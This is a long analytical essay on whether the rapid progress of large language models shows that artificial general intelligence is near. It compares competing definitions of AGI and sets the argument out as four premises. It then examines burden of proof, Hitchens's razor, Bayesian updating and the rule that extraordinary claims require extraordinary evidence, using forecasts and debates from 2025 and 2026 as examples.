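# Does progress on large language models show that artificial general intelligence is near? The argument and its burden of proof

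## The claim that AGI is near and the argument for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that would match people across roughly the whole range of cognitive tasks. The term dates back to at least 1997. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, quotes a definition from that year, which describes machines that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. For years few people took the goal seriously. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser quotes Ben Goertzel, a member of the small AGI community of the 1990s, as recalling that anyone who talked of building thinking machines was considered a "nutcase".

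Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, have improved so quickly on tests that many people now infer that AGI is a few years away, and some hold that it has already arrived. Critics reply that rapid progress on tests is not enough to establish such a large conclusion. Proponents seldom write out their argument in full. It has four premises, which require different kinds of evidence.

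### What a large language model is

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers run enormous quantities of text through the network. At each position, the training program adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. Training lowers the average of −log p(next word | preceding words), which would reach zero only if the network predicted every word with certainty. To generate text, a program uses the network's probabilities to pick a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

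In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like those that scored well more probable. Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser or a computer that can run code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's flagship model of September 2026, credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model act as its developers intend). After training, the adjustable numbers usually stay fixed, so what a model picks up during a conversation lasts only as long as it can consult a record of it.

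Pretraining is the main reason to think that LLMs might be general. Predicting the next word of any text takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that this makes language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that has mastered it can go on to develop much broader abilities. Reinforcement learning gives some reason for doubt, because developers choose the tasks, often ones that a program can score. A model that has practised on such tasks may do well on similar tests without having become more capable in general.

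### Five claims that people run together

Someone who says that LLMs point to AGI may have any of the following in mind:

- LLMs are improving fast.
- AGI is possible.
- LLMs are the route to AGI.
- AGI will arrive within some stated number of years.
- AGI is already here.

The claim that LLMs are improving fast is about the record so far, and one can accept it and reject all the others. The claim that AGI is possible is about what machines could do in principle. Goertzel and his colleagues assumed this long before LLMs existed, and no benchmark result from 2026 bears on it very directly. The claim that LLMs are the route to AGI is about method. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer whom Musser interviewed, doesn't object to the goal, but he expects a truly intelligent system to be far more compact than today's models and to be trained on far less text. Giving a date is a further claim, because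 LLMs could be the right route and still take a very long time to lead to AGI.

The claim that AGI is already here needs no forecast, only a definition and evidence that a current system meets it. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig took this position in 2023. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, took it in February 2026, and executives of OpenAI and Nvidia did so after Astra's release in September. The five claims are easy to confuse because the same charts illustrate all of them. But a chart of rising scores directly supports only the claim about speed. It supports the claims about method, date and arrival only with further assumptions.

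### What would count as AGI

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system that only matches humans does not qualify. The charter does not specify whether "most" is measured by tasks, hours or wages. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI also uses a looser description in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which refers to systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans such systems would be smarter than, and at what.

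The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a far more demanding economic definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines an AGI as a commercially available system that meets two criteria. First, in every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A system that outperformed people at most paid work but not at psychotherapy, for example, could satisfy OpenAI's charter but fail this definition, and so could one that outperformed people at everything but cost ten times the human wage.

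Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system "able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This definition does not mention the labour market or specify a cost, and it leaves open whether the standard is an average person or the best one.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, try to make an idea of this kind measurable. They define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". Their test covers ten abilities derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test data: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each contributes up to ten percentage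 points to an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills, and they do not offer the score as a predictor of automation. They also chose to weight the abilities equally, so speed counts for as much as reasoning, and a system could reach 90% while remembering nothing from one day to the next.

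ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests out of unfamiliar puzzles and games, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". By this definition, which concerns learning rather than accomplishment, a machine that performs a thousand tasks after practising each a million times has not shown general intelligence.

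Separating how general a system is from how good it is clears up some of the confusion. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first LLMs were general even though they were barely articulate. Google DeepMind used this distinction to define five levels of AGI, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". METR describes "Emerging" as matching unskilled people in non-physical tasks. A 2023 chatbot already counts as AGI at this lowest level.

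A more radical objection is that the standard itself is not general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival and left them unable to see how much lies outside that range. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, who is hopeless against an ordinary modern program and so is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited amounts of these, and that with finite resources people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

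Goldfeder and colleagues seem to be right about the word "general", but it is less clear that their point bears on the dispute about LLMs. Most people who expect AGI soon mean a machine with the breadth of a human being, and human breadth is still a good standard of comparison even if it covers only a narrow part of some larger range of abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop that standard and aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do things that people cannot.

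### One system, several verdicts

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on performance. It failed under the ability-by-ability definition, the one based on learning, and Google DeepMind's scale, where the usual idea of AGI corresponds to "Competent", one grade above "Emerging". It remained undecided under the economic definition for lack of evidence that the systems replace labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, with evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise needs repeating on a newer system.

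Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president have both called GPT-6 Astra AGI, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition. Astra would presumably meet the standard of Chen and colleagues, who look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them. They rank the evidence in three tiers. Erika Johnson, describing their article for the University of California, lists these as ordinary conversation, expert performance and revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues credited models older than Astra with the first two tiers, and they do not think general intelligence requires the third, which few humans reach.

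It is unclear whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's own charter. Astra does well on many tests of professional work, but these tests don't measure how much paid work it could do better than the people now doing it. Astra fairly clearly falls short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Neither test covers every occupation, but it would be odd for a system that beats strong professionals at nine tasks in ten to fail so often. The table in *A Definition of AGI* stops at GPT-5 and so does not cover Astra, but a system that still scored zero for memory storage could not get past 90%. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels in its games, but it does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small, closed worlds. Toby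 Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he is confident that people will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This is a prediction, but a sizeable group of such failures would be enough to show that Astra does not meet Hassabis's standard of "pretty much any" task.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* gives a similarly mixed assessment of a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which it calls "almost" AGI. It defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. When asked for original research, the model found a clever question about company registration fees and good data to answer it, but its paper ran to 182 pages because it added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. This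 is one user's judgement after early access, but it illustrates how a model can fall just short of even a lenient standard.

Some philosophers deny that any definition of this type could settle the matter. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin objects to Chen and colleagues that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could do any task done through a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore relevant evidence. If Maudlin is right, even a perfect score would not show that AGI has arrived. This objection matters less to someone who only wants to know when machines will be able to do most people's work.

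The definition of AGI also has financial consequences. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025 gave Microsoft first use of OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI declares AGI. It also required a panel of experts to verify the declaration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but added that it is close.

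### The argument in four premises

The inference from LLM progress to near AGI goes as follows:

1. LLMs have improved fast on many tests.
2. The gains are in general capability, and not only in the skills that the tests sample.
3. The gains will continue, and the present approach lacks no ingredient that AGI requires.
4. The remaining distance to AGI is short.

Therefore AGI is near.

If the premises are true and "AGI" keeps one meaning throughout, the conclusion is hard to resist. But the meaning often shifts. Aguilera Briones argues that the claim that AGI has arrived is persuasive because it pairs, without saying so, a lenient measure of achievement with a label that suggests a demanding one. Writers can make the same mistake when they argue that AGI is near. They can measure the remaining distance to a system that does well on many cognitive tasks, then announce the arrival of one that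 could replace every office worker.

Hardly anyone disputes that the scores have risen fast. GPT-5 scored twice as high as GPT-4 on the AGI measure of Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. METR tracks the longest software tasks that a model completes four times out of five, measured by how long they take skilled humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a single model added in the spring of 2026 raised that length from an hour and a half to just over three hours.

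The first disputed premise is that these are gains in general capability. Agüera y Arcas's point about language supports it, as does the variety of things one model can do. Walsh and Rebecca Johnson both object that a high score establishes strong performance on that test and little beyond it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares this dispute to an older one in psychology about the general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across many tests. Psychologists who agree on the statistics still disagree over whether the factor reflects one underlying ability. Similarly, people can accept every published score of an LLM and still disagree over what, if anything, underlies them all.

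Bach and LeCun, among others, reject the premise that nothing is missing. Bach thinks a system that has to train on the internet before it can reason has poor sample efficiency, meaning that it needs too much data to learn. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took a single year. This reply works for skills that a model already has, but not obviously for a job whose content changes every month, where slow learning would lead to poor performance. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, recommend building on world models, which let a system plan by predicting how an environment will respond to an action.

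How far there is still to go also depends on the definition. By Chen and colleagues' definition, AGI is already here. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, the score rose 30 points between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, and the remaining 43 points would take a little under three years at the same pace. But 23 of those 43 points are for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, and GPT-5 scored exactly the same as GPT-4 on all three. If each ability kept improving at its own rate, the total would never reach 100%. A proponent can fairly answer that an ability may stay at zero and then jump, as on-the-spot reasoning did when it rose from zero to seven points out of ten between the same two models. Two models are weak evidence for either extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who were given a much stricter definition, put the median year at 2050, on the condition that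 AGI arrives this century.

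## Who must prove what: burden of proof and Hitchens's razor

Many critics of the argument for near AGI offer no forecast of their own. They say that those who make the claim have the burden of proof, meaning a duty to give reasons, and that nobody else has to accept the claim until they do. The demand is fair, but it confuses a rule for debates with a rule for beliefs. In a debate, the burden determines who has to speak next and who loses by staying silent. A person thinking alone has nobody to pass the burden to and has to judge how much confidence the evidence supports, so someone can lose a debate about AGI and still be right to expect it soon.

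### The burden in a debate

Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, defines the burden as an allocation, made within a dialogue, of how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. He distinguishes a global burden, which lasts for the whole discussion, from a local burden, which applies to a single move. On an account that Walton takes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, someone who opens a discussion by claiming that AGI is near has the global burden throughout. But a critic who replies that LLMs will never learn from experience has a local burden to support that claim. *Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* describes a presumption as a device for shifting a local burden from one side to the other. In Walton's example, a court presumes that a person who disappeared without explanation more than seven years ago is dead, and anyone who disagrees must then produce evidence.

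How much a critic has to prove depends on what the critic is trying to do. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, call a discussion a dispute if each side has a thesis, and a dissent if one side has a thesis and the other only doubts it. In an example they borrow from the legal scholar J. H. Wigmore, an owner wants an investor to put money into a property, and a second person advises against it. The investor will pay only after learning that the property is profitable. If the owner fails to persuade the investor, the investor keeps the money, so the adviser can win without saying anything. Wigmore called the owner's burden the "risk of nonpersuasion". The owner's failure to persuade the investor doesn't show that the property is a bad investment.

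A critic who says "you have not shown that AGI is near" does not need evidence that it isn't near, but one who says "AGI is not near" is making a claim and, like the proponent, needs evidence for it. The two statements sound alike, so it is easy to defend the first and believe one has established the second.

### The burden on belief

Courts have to reach a verdict, so they need a rule about how much evidence is enough. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) argue in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* that critical discussion often aims only to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, so it may not matter whether that belief passes a threshold such as "reasonable doubt". Walton and Macagno defend the legal model, arguing that nobody can tell whether an argument is relevant or fallacious without knowing what the parties set out to prove. The legal model suits a question that needs a yes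 or a no, such as whether Astra is AGI, but estimating the probability of AGI by 2032 doesn't require a threshold.

Walton describes a debate scored by how much each side changes the audience's opinion. *The Great Debate*, a Canadian television programme, had its audience vote before and after the speeches, and the side that gained support won. If the plausibility of the proponent's thesis goes from x to y during the debate, and that of the respondent's thesis from u to z, the proponent wins if y − x is greater than z − u. A speaker who raises an audience's probability for AGI by 2032 from 1% to 10% wins under this rule, even though the audience should still think it unlikely.

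Thinking in degrees also helps to explain when a lack of evidence counts against a claim. Logic textbooks list the "argument from ignorance", which concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, as a fallacy. Walton describes it as a shift from having no commitment to a proposition to being committed to its negation, but he does not think the shift is always a mistake. If a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that a man is a Soviet spy, it is reasonable to conclude, tentatively, that he isn't one. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, hold that such arguments can be strong or weak depending on their content. Bayindir and colleagues at Cardiff University report experimental evidence for a Bayesian account of the difference, in which people revise a probability according to how well each hypothesis predicted what they observed.

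For Bob, the calculation is:

P(spy | nothing found) = P(nothing found | spy) × P(spy) ÷ P(nothing found)

Suppose Bob had a 10% chance of being a spy before an investigation, and that investigators never find evidence against an innocent person. If their search had a 90% chance of exposing a spy, finding nothing lowers the probability that Bob is one to 0.01 ÷ 0.91, or about 1%. If it had only a 10% chance, the probability falls only to 0.09 ÷ 0.99, or about 9%. Finding no evidence counts more strongly against a claim when the search was more likely to find some if the claim were true.

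How to act is a separate question, because it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Walton gives the example of a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He has no evidence that it is, but he would be foolish to treat it as unloaded.

### Hitchens's razor

The best-known rule for dealing with unsupported claims is Hitchens's razor, named after the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who wrote that "what can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence". Hitchens (2003) used the sentence in *Mommie Dearest*, a column attacking the veneration of Mother Teresa, and again in his 2007 book *God Is Not Great*. It has a Latin forerunner, *quod gratis asseritur, gratis negatur*, which means that what someone freely asserts, anyone may freely deny.

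In the 2003 column, Hitchens cited the razor alongside the Sagan standard, which holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and called them "elementary rules of logic". Strictly speaking, neither is a rule of logic, because neither is about which conclusions follow from which premises. The Sagan standard is about how much evidence a surprising claim needs, whereas the razor applies only to claims made without evidence.

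The word "dismissed" is ambiguous. The razor is sound if dismissing a claim means declining to believe it, but defeats itself if dismissing means asserting the opposite, as the Latin word for "denied" suggests. Suppose someone says, with no evidence, that the number of stars in the galaxy is even. A listener who dismisses this by concluding that the number is odd has also made an assertion without evidence, so by the same rule anyone can dismiss that and conclude that the number is even. The philosopher Michael Antony argued similarly in 2010 that if the razor counts against religious belief, it would seem to count against atheism too, unless atheists have evidence of their own.

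The razor is weaker than the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford's rule. Walton quotes Clifford as saying that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James replied that such a strict rule would stifle action, because people have to act on reasonable beliefs that they cannot confirm. Hitchens's razor avoids this objection because it covers only claims made with no evidence at all, but that also means it rules out far fewer claims. Once a speaker offers some evidence, even poor evidence, a critic has to explain what is wrong with it. The theologian Randal Rauser has complained that people who use the razor tend to skip this step.

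### Brockman, Huang and the missing definition

In early September 2026, at a briefing on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Information Age reported. He thought people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on 7 September that "AGI has arrived". Three days later AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

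Huang doesn't define AGI, so listeners can't tell which sense he means. He names no test, so nobody can check the claim. He also sets no threshold, so even a low score on a test couldn't count against it.

Huang knows the field, so his word is some evidence for his sentence, and the razor does not strictly apply to it, although it looks like a good candidate. Walton argues that an appeal to expert opinion can reasonably shift the burden to the other side. When Walton and Macagno continue the property example, the owner cites a town planner who expects prices in the area to rise. The opponent answers that the planner is the owner's brother-in-law, and the owner replies that many other experts agree. Huang is in something like the planner's position, because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. His interest weakens his testimony without showing that he is wrong, and support from someone without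 that interest would strengthen it again. ARC Prize, which tested Astra independently, was well placed to give such support but declined to call the model AGI.

Brockman's case is different. He hedged most of what he said, and a weaker claim needs less support. He also cited Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets, and its result on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of games. By then, OpenAI had published Astra's scores on many other tests. Critics cannot use the razor to dismiss a claim with this much evidence, even if the evidence turns out to fall well short. They have to compare the evidence with the claim.

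AGI Society did this by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. These range from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse as a person would, to ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage had said that success on at least eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality, the sort of threshold that Brockman and Huang left out. For some tests, including Turing's, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also stated that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

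The evidence also has to come from the system the claim is about. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. AGI Society noted that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. If the proof survives scrutiny, it will be good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but much weaker evidence that AGI arrived with the model Huang named.

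Critics of AGI claims tend to reason as Hitchens did without mentioning him. Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that on the public evidence she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, "because there is no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" by which to judge. This is a good reason to withhold belief but not to assert that Astra is not AGI, because a denial needs a stable definition as much as an affirmation does. Toby Walsh went further and said he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He predicted that people will find simple tasks it fails, which gives him a burden of proof that finding such tasks would meet.

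Walsh also thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of what "general" means. If he is right, it is unfair to fault Brockman for not naming one, but Brockman could have named a group of tests and a pass mark.

The missing definition should hardly change anyone's probability that Astra is AGI. Executives with something to promote would probably leave out a definition whether or not the product met one. The arithmetic of the spy case suggests that an omission about equally likely either way is little evidence against the claim. The omission is, however, a reason to rely on the test results instead of the announcement.

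### A confident denial

Sceptics who make forecasts have to meet the same standard. In October 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, a writer who doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI, put the chance of AGI by 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%. Bouchard thought it less likely than Jill Stein winning the 2028 US presidential election for the Green Party, and claimed at least 95% confidence in the estimate. This is a very strong claim, because it puts the probability that AGI will not arrive by 2032 above 99.9%.

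Bouchard had evidence for a good part of it. Confident predictions about AI had failed before, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would automate all radiology jobs within five years. Bouchard argued that benchmarks consist mostly of tasks simple enough for software to grade, which leaves out much intellectual work, and that the gains from making LLMs larger were running out. The definition was also demanding, since it required an AGI to learn from as little data as people need. Some of the evidence was soon out of date. Bouchard pointed out that the best systems solved under 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and within a year Astra was doing well on that test's successor. Still, a proponent who wants to reject the argument about LLMs has to answer Bouchard's evidence.

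Steven Byrnes, who works on technical AI safety, objected to a different step. He agrees with Bouchard that LLMs will not become AGI, but argues that a probability for AGI by 2032 has to cover every route, including approaches that hardly anyone has heard of. Bouchard's only comment on these was that a new approach was "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

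In 2018, LLMs were the subject of a research paper or two. Byrnes asked how people then would have reacted to a prediction that this obscure approach would, within seven years, produce systems that pass PhD qualifying exams in every field. The prediction would have sounded absurd, but in Byrnes's view it came true. He offered this as suggestive evidence, not proof. It led him to start at about 50-50 on whether going from obscure papers to AGI takes seven years or less. He would not have objected to an estimate below 20%, but he thought nobody could justify an estimate of around 0.1%.

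Bouchard answered that the comparison was not persuasive. Byrnes replied that he had given at least some evidence, while Bouchard had given none for this step. This reply applies Hitchens's reasoning to a sceptic, and Bouchard accepted that the complaint was reasonable. Bouchard explained that the judgement about new approaches was an intuition from watching progress in AI, and that other comparisons suggest much longer waits. Bouchard counted 41 years from backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to AlexNet, an image-recognition network that showed how well they could work. Bouchard also counted 73 years from the first theories of neural networks to AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Byrnes answered that the right approach may already have been in development for a decade or more, unnoticed because it has done nothing impressive yet.

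Bouchard also explained that the 0.1% figure covered AGI by any route, and that the seven-year step had no separate estimate. This makes the position harder to defend. Setting LLMs aside, let q be the probability that someone has found the right approach or will find it soon, and let r be the probability that the approach then leads to AGI by 2032. The chance of AGI by this route is q × r, which Bouchard needs to keep below 0.001. If r is 50%, roughly where Byrnes would start, q has to be below 0.2%. If r is only 5%, q still has to be below 2%. Yet Bouchard describes q as "basically unknowable". Without a reason to think q is low, Bouchard has to argue that r is tiny, and an intuition from watching the field is weak support for that.

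The exchange shows that Bouchard's extreme confidence is unjustified, but it does not make AGI by 2032 likely. Byrnes's own median date is somewhat later than 2032. His comparison also has a weakness, because LLMs are the approach that succeeded, and a fair sample would include the many research programmes from 2018 that failed. His argument does little to challenge a sceptic who puts the chance at a few per cent.

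### Who picks the default

Some people who expect AGI soon distrust any appeal to the burden of proof. If everyone must assume that AGI is not near until someone proves otherwise, that assumption decides every inconclusive debate in the sceptics' favour before it begins.

The maxim that whoever asserts must prove can put the burden on either side, because people can word the same disagreement in either direction. A proponent asserts that LLMs will reach AGI. A sceptic who says that a missing ingredient will stop them is also asserting something, and the proponent can demand proof of the barrier. Walton mentions a legal doctrine, contributory negligence, that shows how the placement of the burden can affect the outcome. Under this doctrine, people injured through someone else's carelessness cannot recover damages if their own carelessness contributed. In some American states the injured person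 has to prove that they were careful, while in England and other American states the defendant has to prove that the injured person wasn't. If nobody has evidence on this point, the injured person loses on it under the first rule and wins on it under the second.

Walton and Macagno discuss Richard Gaskins, who worries that a growing share of public argument comes down to "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". They also report the evidence scholar Ronald Allen's reply that courts tell both parties the standard of proof before the trial begins, so nobody can shift the burden unnoticed. The dispute over AGI has no judge and no agreed standard, so Gaskins's worry still largely applies to it.

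Some proponents accept the burden and argue that the evidence has already met it. A more general answer is to ask everyone for a probability. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2032 also gives it a 70% chance of not arriving by then, and needs reasons for both numbers because they express a single judgement. A forecast of 0.1% needs support as much as a forecast of 90% does, so neither side can treat its position as the default.

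A stated probability also lets others hold a forecaster to account afterwards. A common scoring rule gives each forecaster a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. If AGI does not arrive by 2032, someone who gave it a 0.1% chance of arriving by then gets a penalty about 0.1 lower than someone who gave it 10%. If it does arrive, their penalty is about 4.6 higher. To minimise their expected penalty, a forecaster choosing between the two should say 0.1% only if they believe the probability is below about 2.2%.

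Bouchard dislikes stating probabilities for such events, arguing that people take invented numbers too seriously. A forecaster can partly meet this objection by giving a range. Someone who has withheld belief, as the razor permits, might honestly say "between 2% and 40%", which commits them to far less than a flat 50% would.

People who use probabilities still have to choose a starting point. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't settle the choice, because the starting probability depends on how the possibilities are divided. The probability that AGI arrives before 2032 starts at 50% if the only alternative is that it doesn't, but at 20% if the alternatives are later in the 2030s, in the 2040s, after that, and never. Choosing a starting probability therefore raises the same problem as choosing a default, though people can argue about the probability with evidence, such as how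 often and how quickly comparable technologies have arrived.

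## Extraordinary claims: how unlikely near AGI is at the outset

Many sceptics think the starting probability for near AGI should be very low. They appeal to the Sagan standard, the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The amount of evidence needed depends on how improbable near AGI was before anyone looked at LLMs. Rough estimates put the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 at a few per cent. At that level, a confident forecast of near AGI needs strong evidence, but far less than a claim of a miracle would.

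### From Hume to Sagan

The rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence goes back at least to 1748, when the philosopher David Hume argued that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence, and that testimony can establish a miracle only if its being false would be even more miraculous. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who developed much of the early mathematics of probability, held that the harder a phenomenon is to accept, the more carefully people should examine it. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the rule its familiar wording in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, while discussing reports of alien visits.

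Hume was thinking of events that contradict an enormous and uniform body of experience, such as a dead man coming back to life. Near AGI isn't extraordinary in that sense. Nobody has built a machine that everyone accepts as AGI, but in 1900 nobody had flown a powered aeroplane either, and the fact that something hasn't been invented is much weaker evidence against it than a law of nature would be. People also call a claim extraordinary because it is unfamiliar or would have large consequences if true. Unfamiliarity depends on who is listening. Large consequences are a good reason to check the evidence before acting on a claim, but they make the claim less likely to be true only if events with such consequences are rare.

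Yarrow Bouchard, the sceptic who put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%, has applied the standard for extraordinary claims to near AGI. In an online discussion, Bouchard called most of the evidence for near AGI "akin to pseudoscience" and compared preparing for AGI to preparing for an alien attack, which the astrophysicist Avi Loeb has warned about. Another participant objected that there are good reasons from physics to think an invasion very unlikely, whereas nobody knows where progress in AI will stop. Bouchard answered that physics does not rule out an invasion, since even a craft as slow as NASA's fastest probe could cross the galaxy in 200 million years.

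Bouchard may be right about the physics, but the comparison works only if near AGI starts out about as improbable as an alien attack. Unlike an alien attack, AGI is a goal that well-funded organisations are pursuing, and there is a historical record of how often scientists and engineers reach such goals.

### The standard in odds

Bayes' rule gives the Sagan standard a precise form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

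Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For Bob, the suspected spy, the prior odds were 1 to 9. A thorough search that found nothing had a likelihood ratio of 1/10, so the posterior odds were 1 to 90.

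In these terms, extraordinary evidence means evidence with a very high likelihood ratio, and it can look ordinary. Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 4,183,006 won a lottery with ten million tickets. The prior odds are about 1 to 10 million. If that ticket won, the paper would print its number 99% of the time. If another ticket won, the paper would print this number only if it made a mistake, which happens 1% of the time, and the mistake happened to produce this number, which has a chance of about 1 in 10 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about a billion, which raises the probability that the ticket won to 99%. The report is strong evidence because the paper is so unlikely to print this particular number by mistake.

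For AGI, the prior odds are hard to estimate. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made one of the fullest attempts in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He considered AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

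Karnofsky considers "that's too wild" a reasonable first reaction to such numbers and says it was his own. He thinks people who react this way usually have some simple comparison in mind that makes the claim look improbable. For example, someone who says their startup will be the next Google has to explain how it differs from the vast number of startups that never came close. He works through several such comparisons for AI and concludes that none imposes a very heavy burden of proof. He discloses that three of the four main comparisons rely on reports by his own foundation.

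### The most important century

The lowest starting probability comes from counting centuries. Karnofsky thought there was a 15% to 30% chance that this century would be the most important in history. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so one picked at random has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* about the odds of being among the most influential people.

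Karnofsky replies that the present century is not a random pick. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive now are among the very earliest, which makes it more plausible that their time is unusually important. The world economy has also grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He thinks it reasonable to expect that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for the launch. He admits that this still leaves a gap of about a hundredfold. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 15% requires a likelihood ratio of about 176, and moving to 30% requires about 428.

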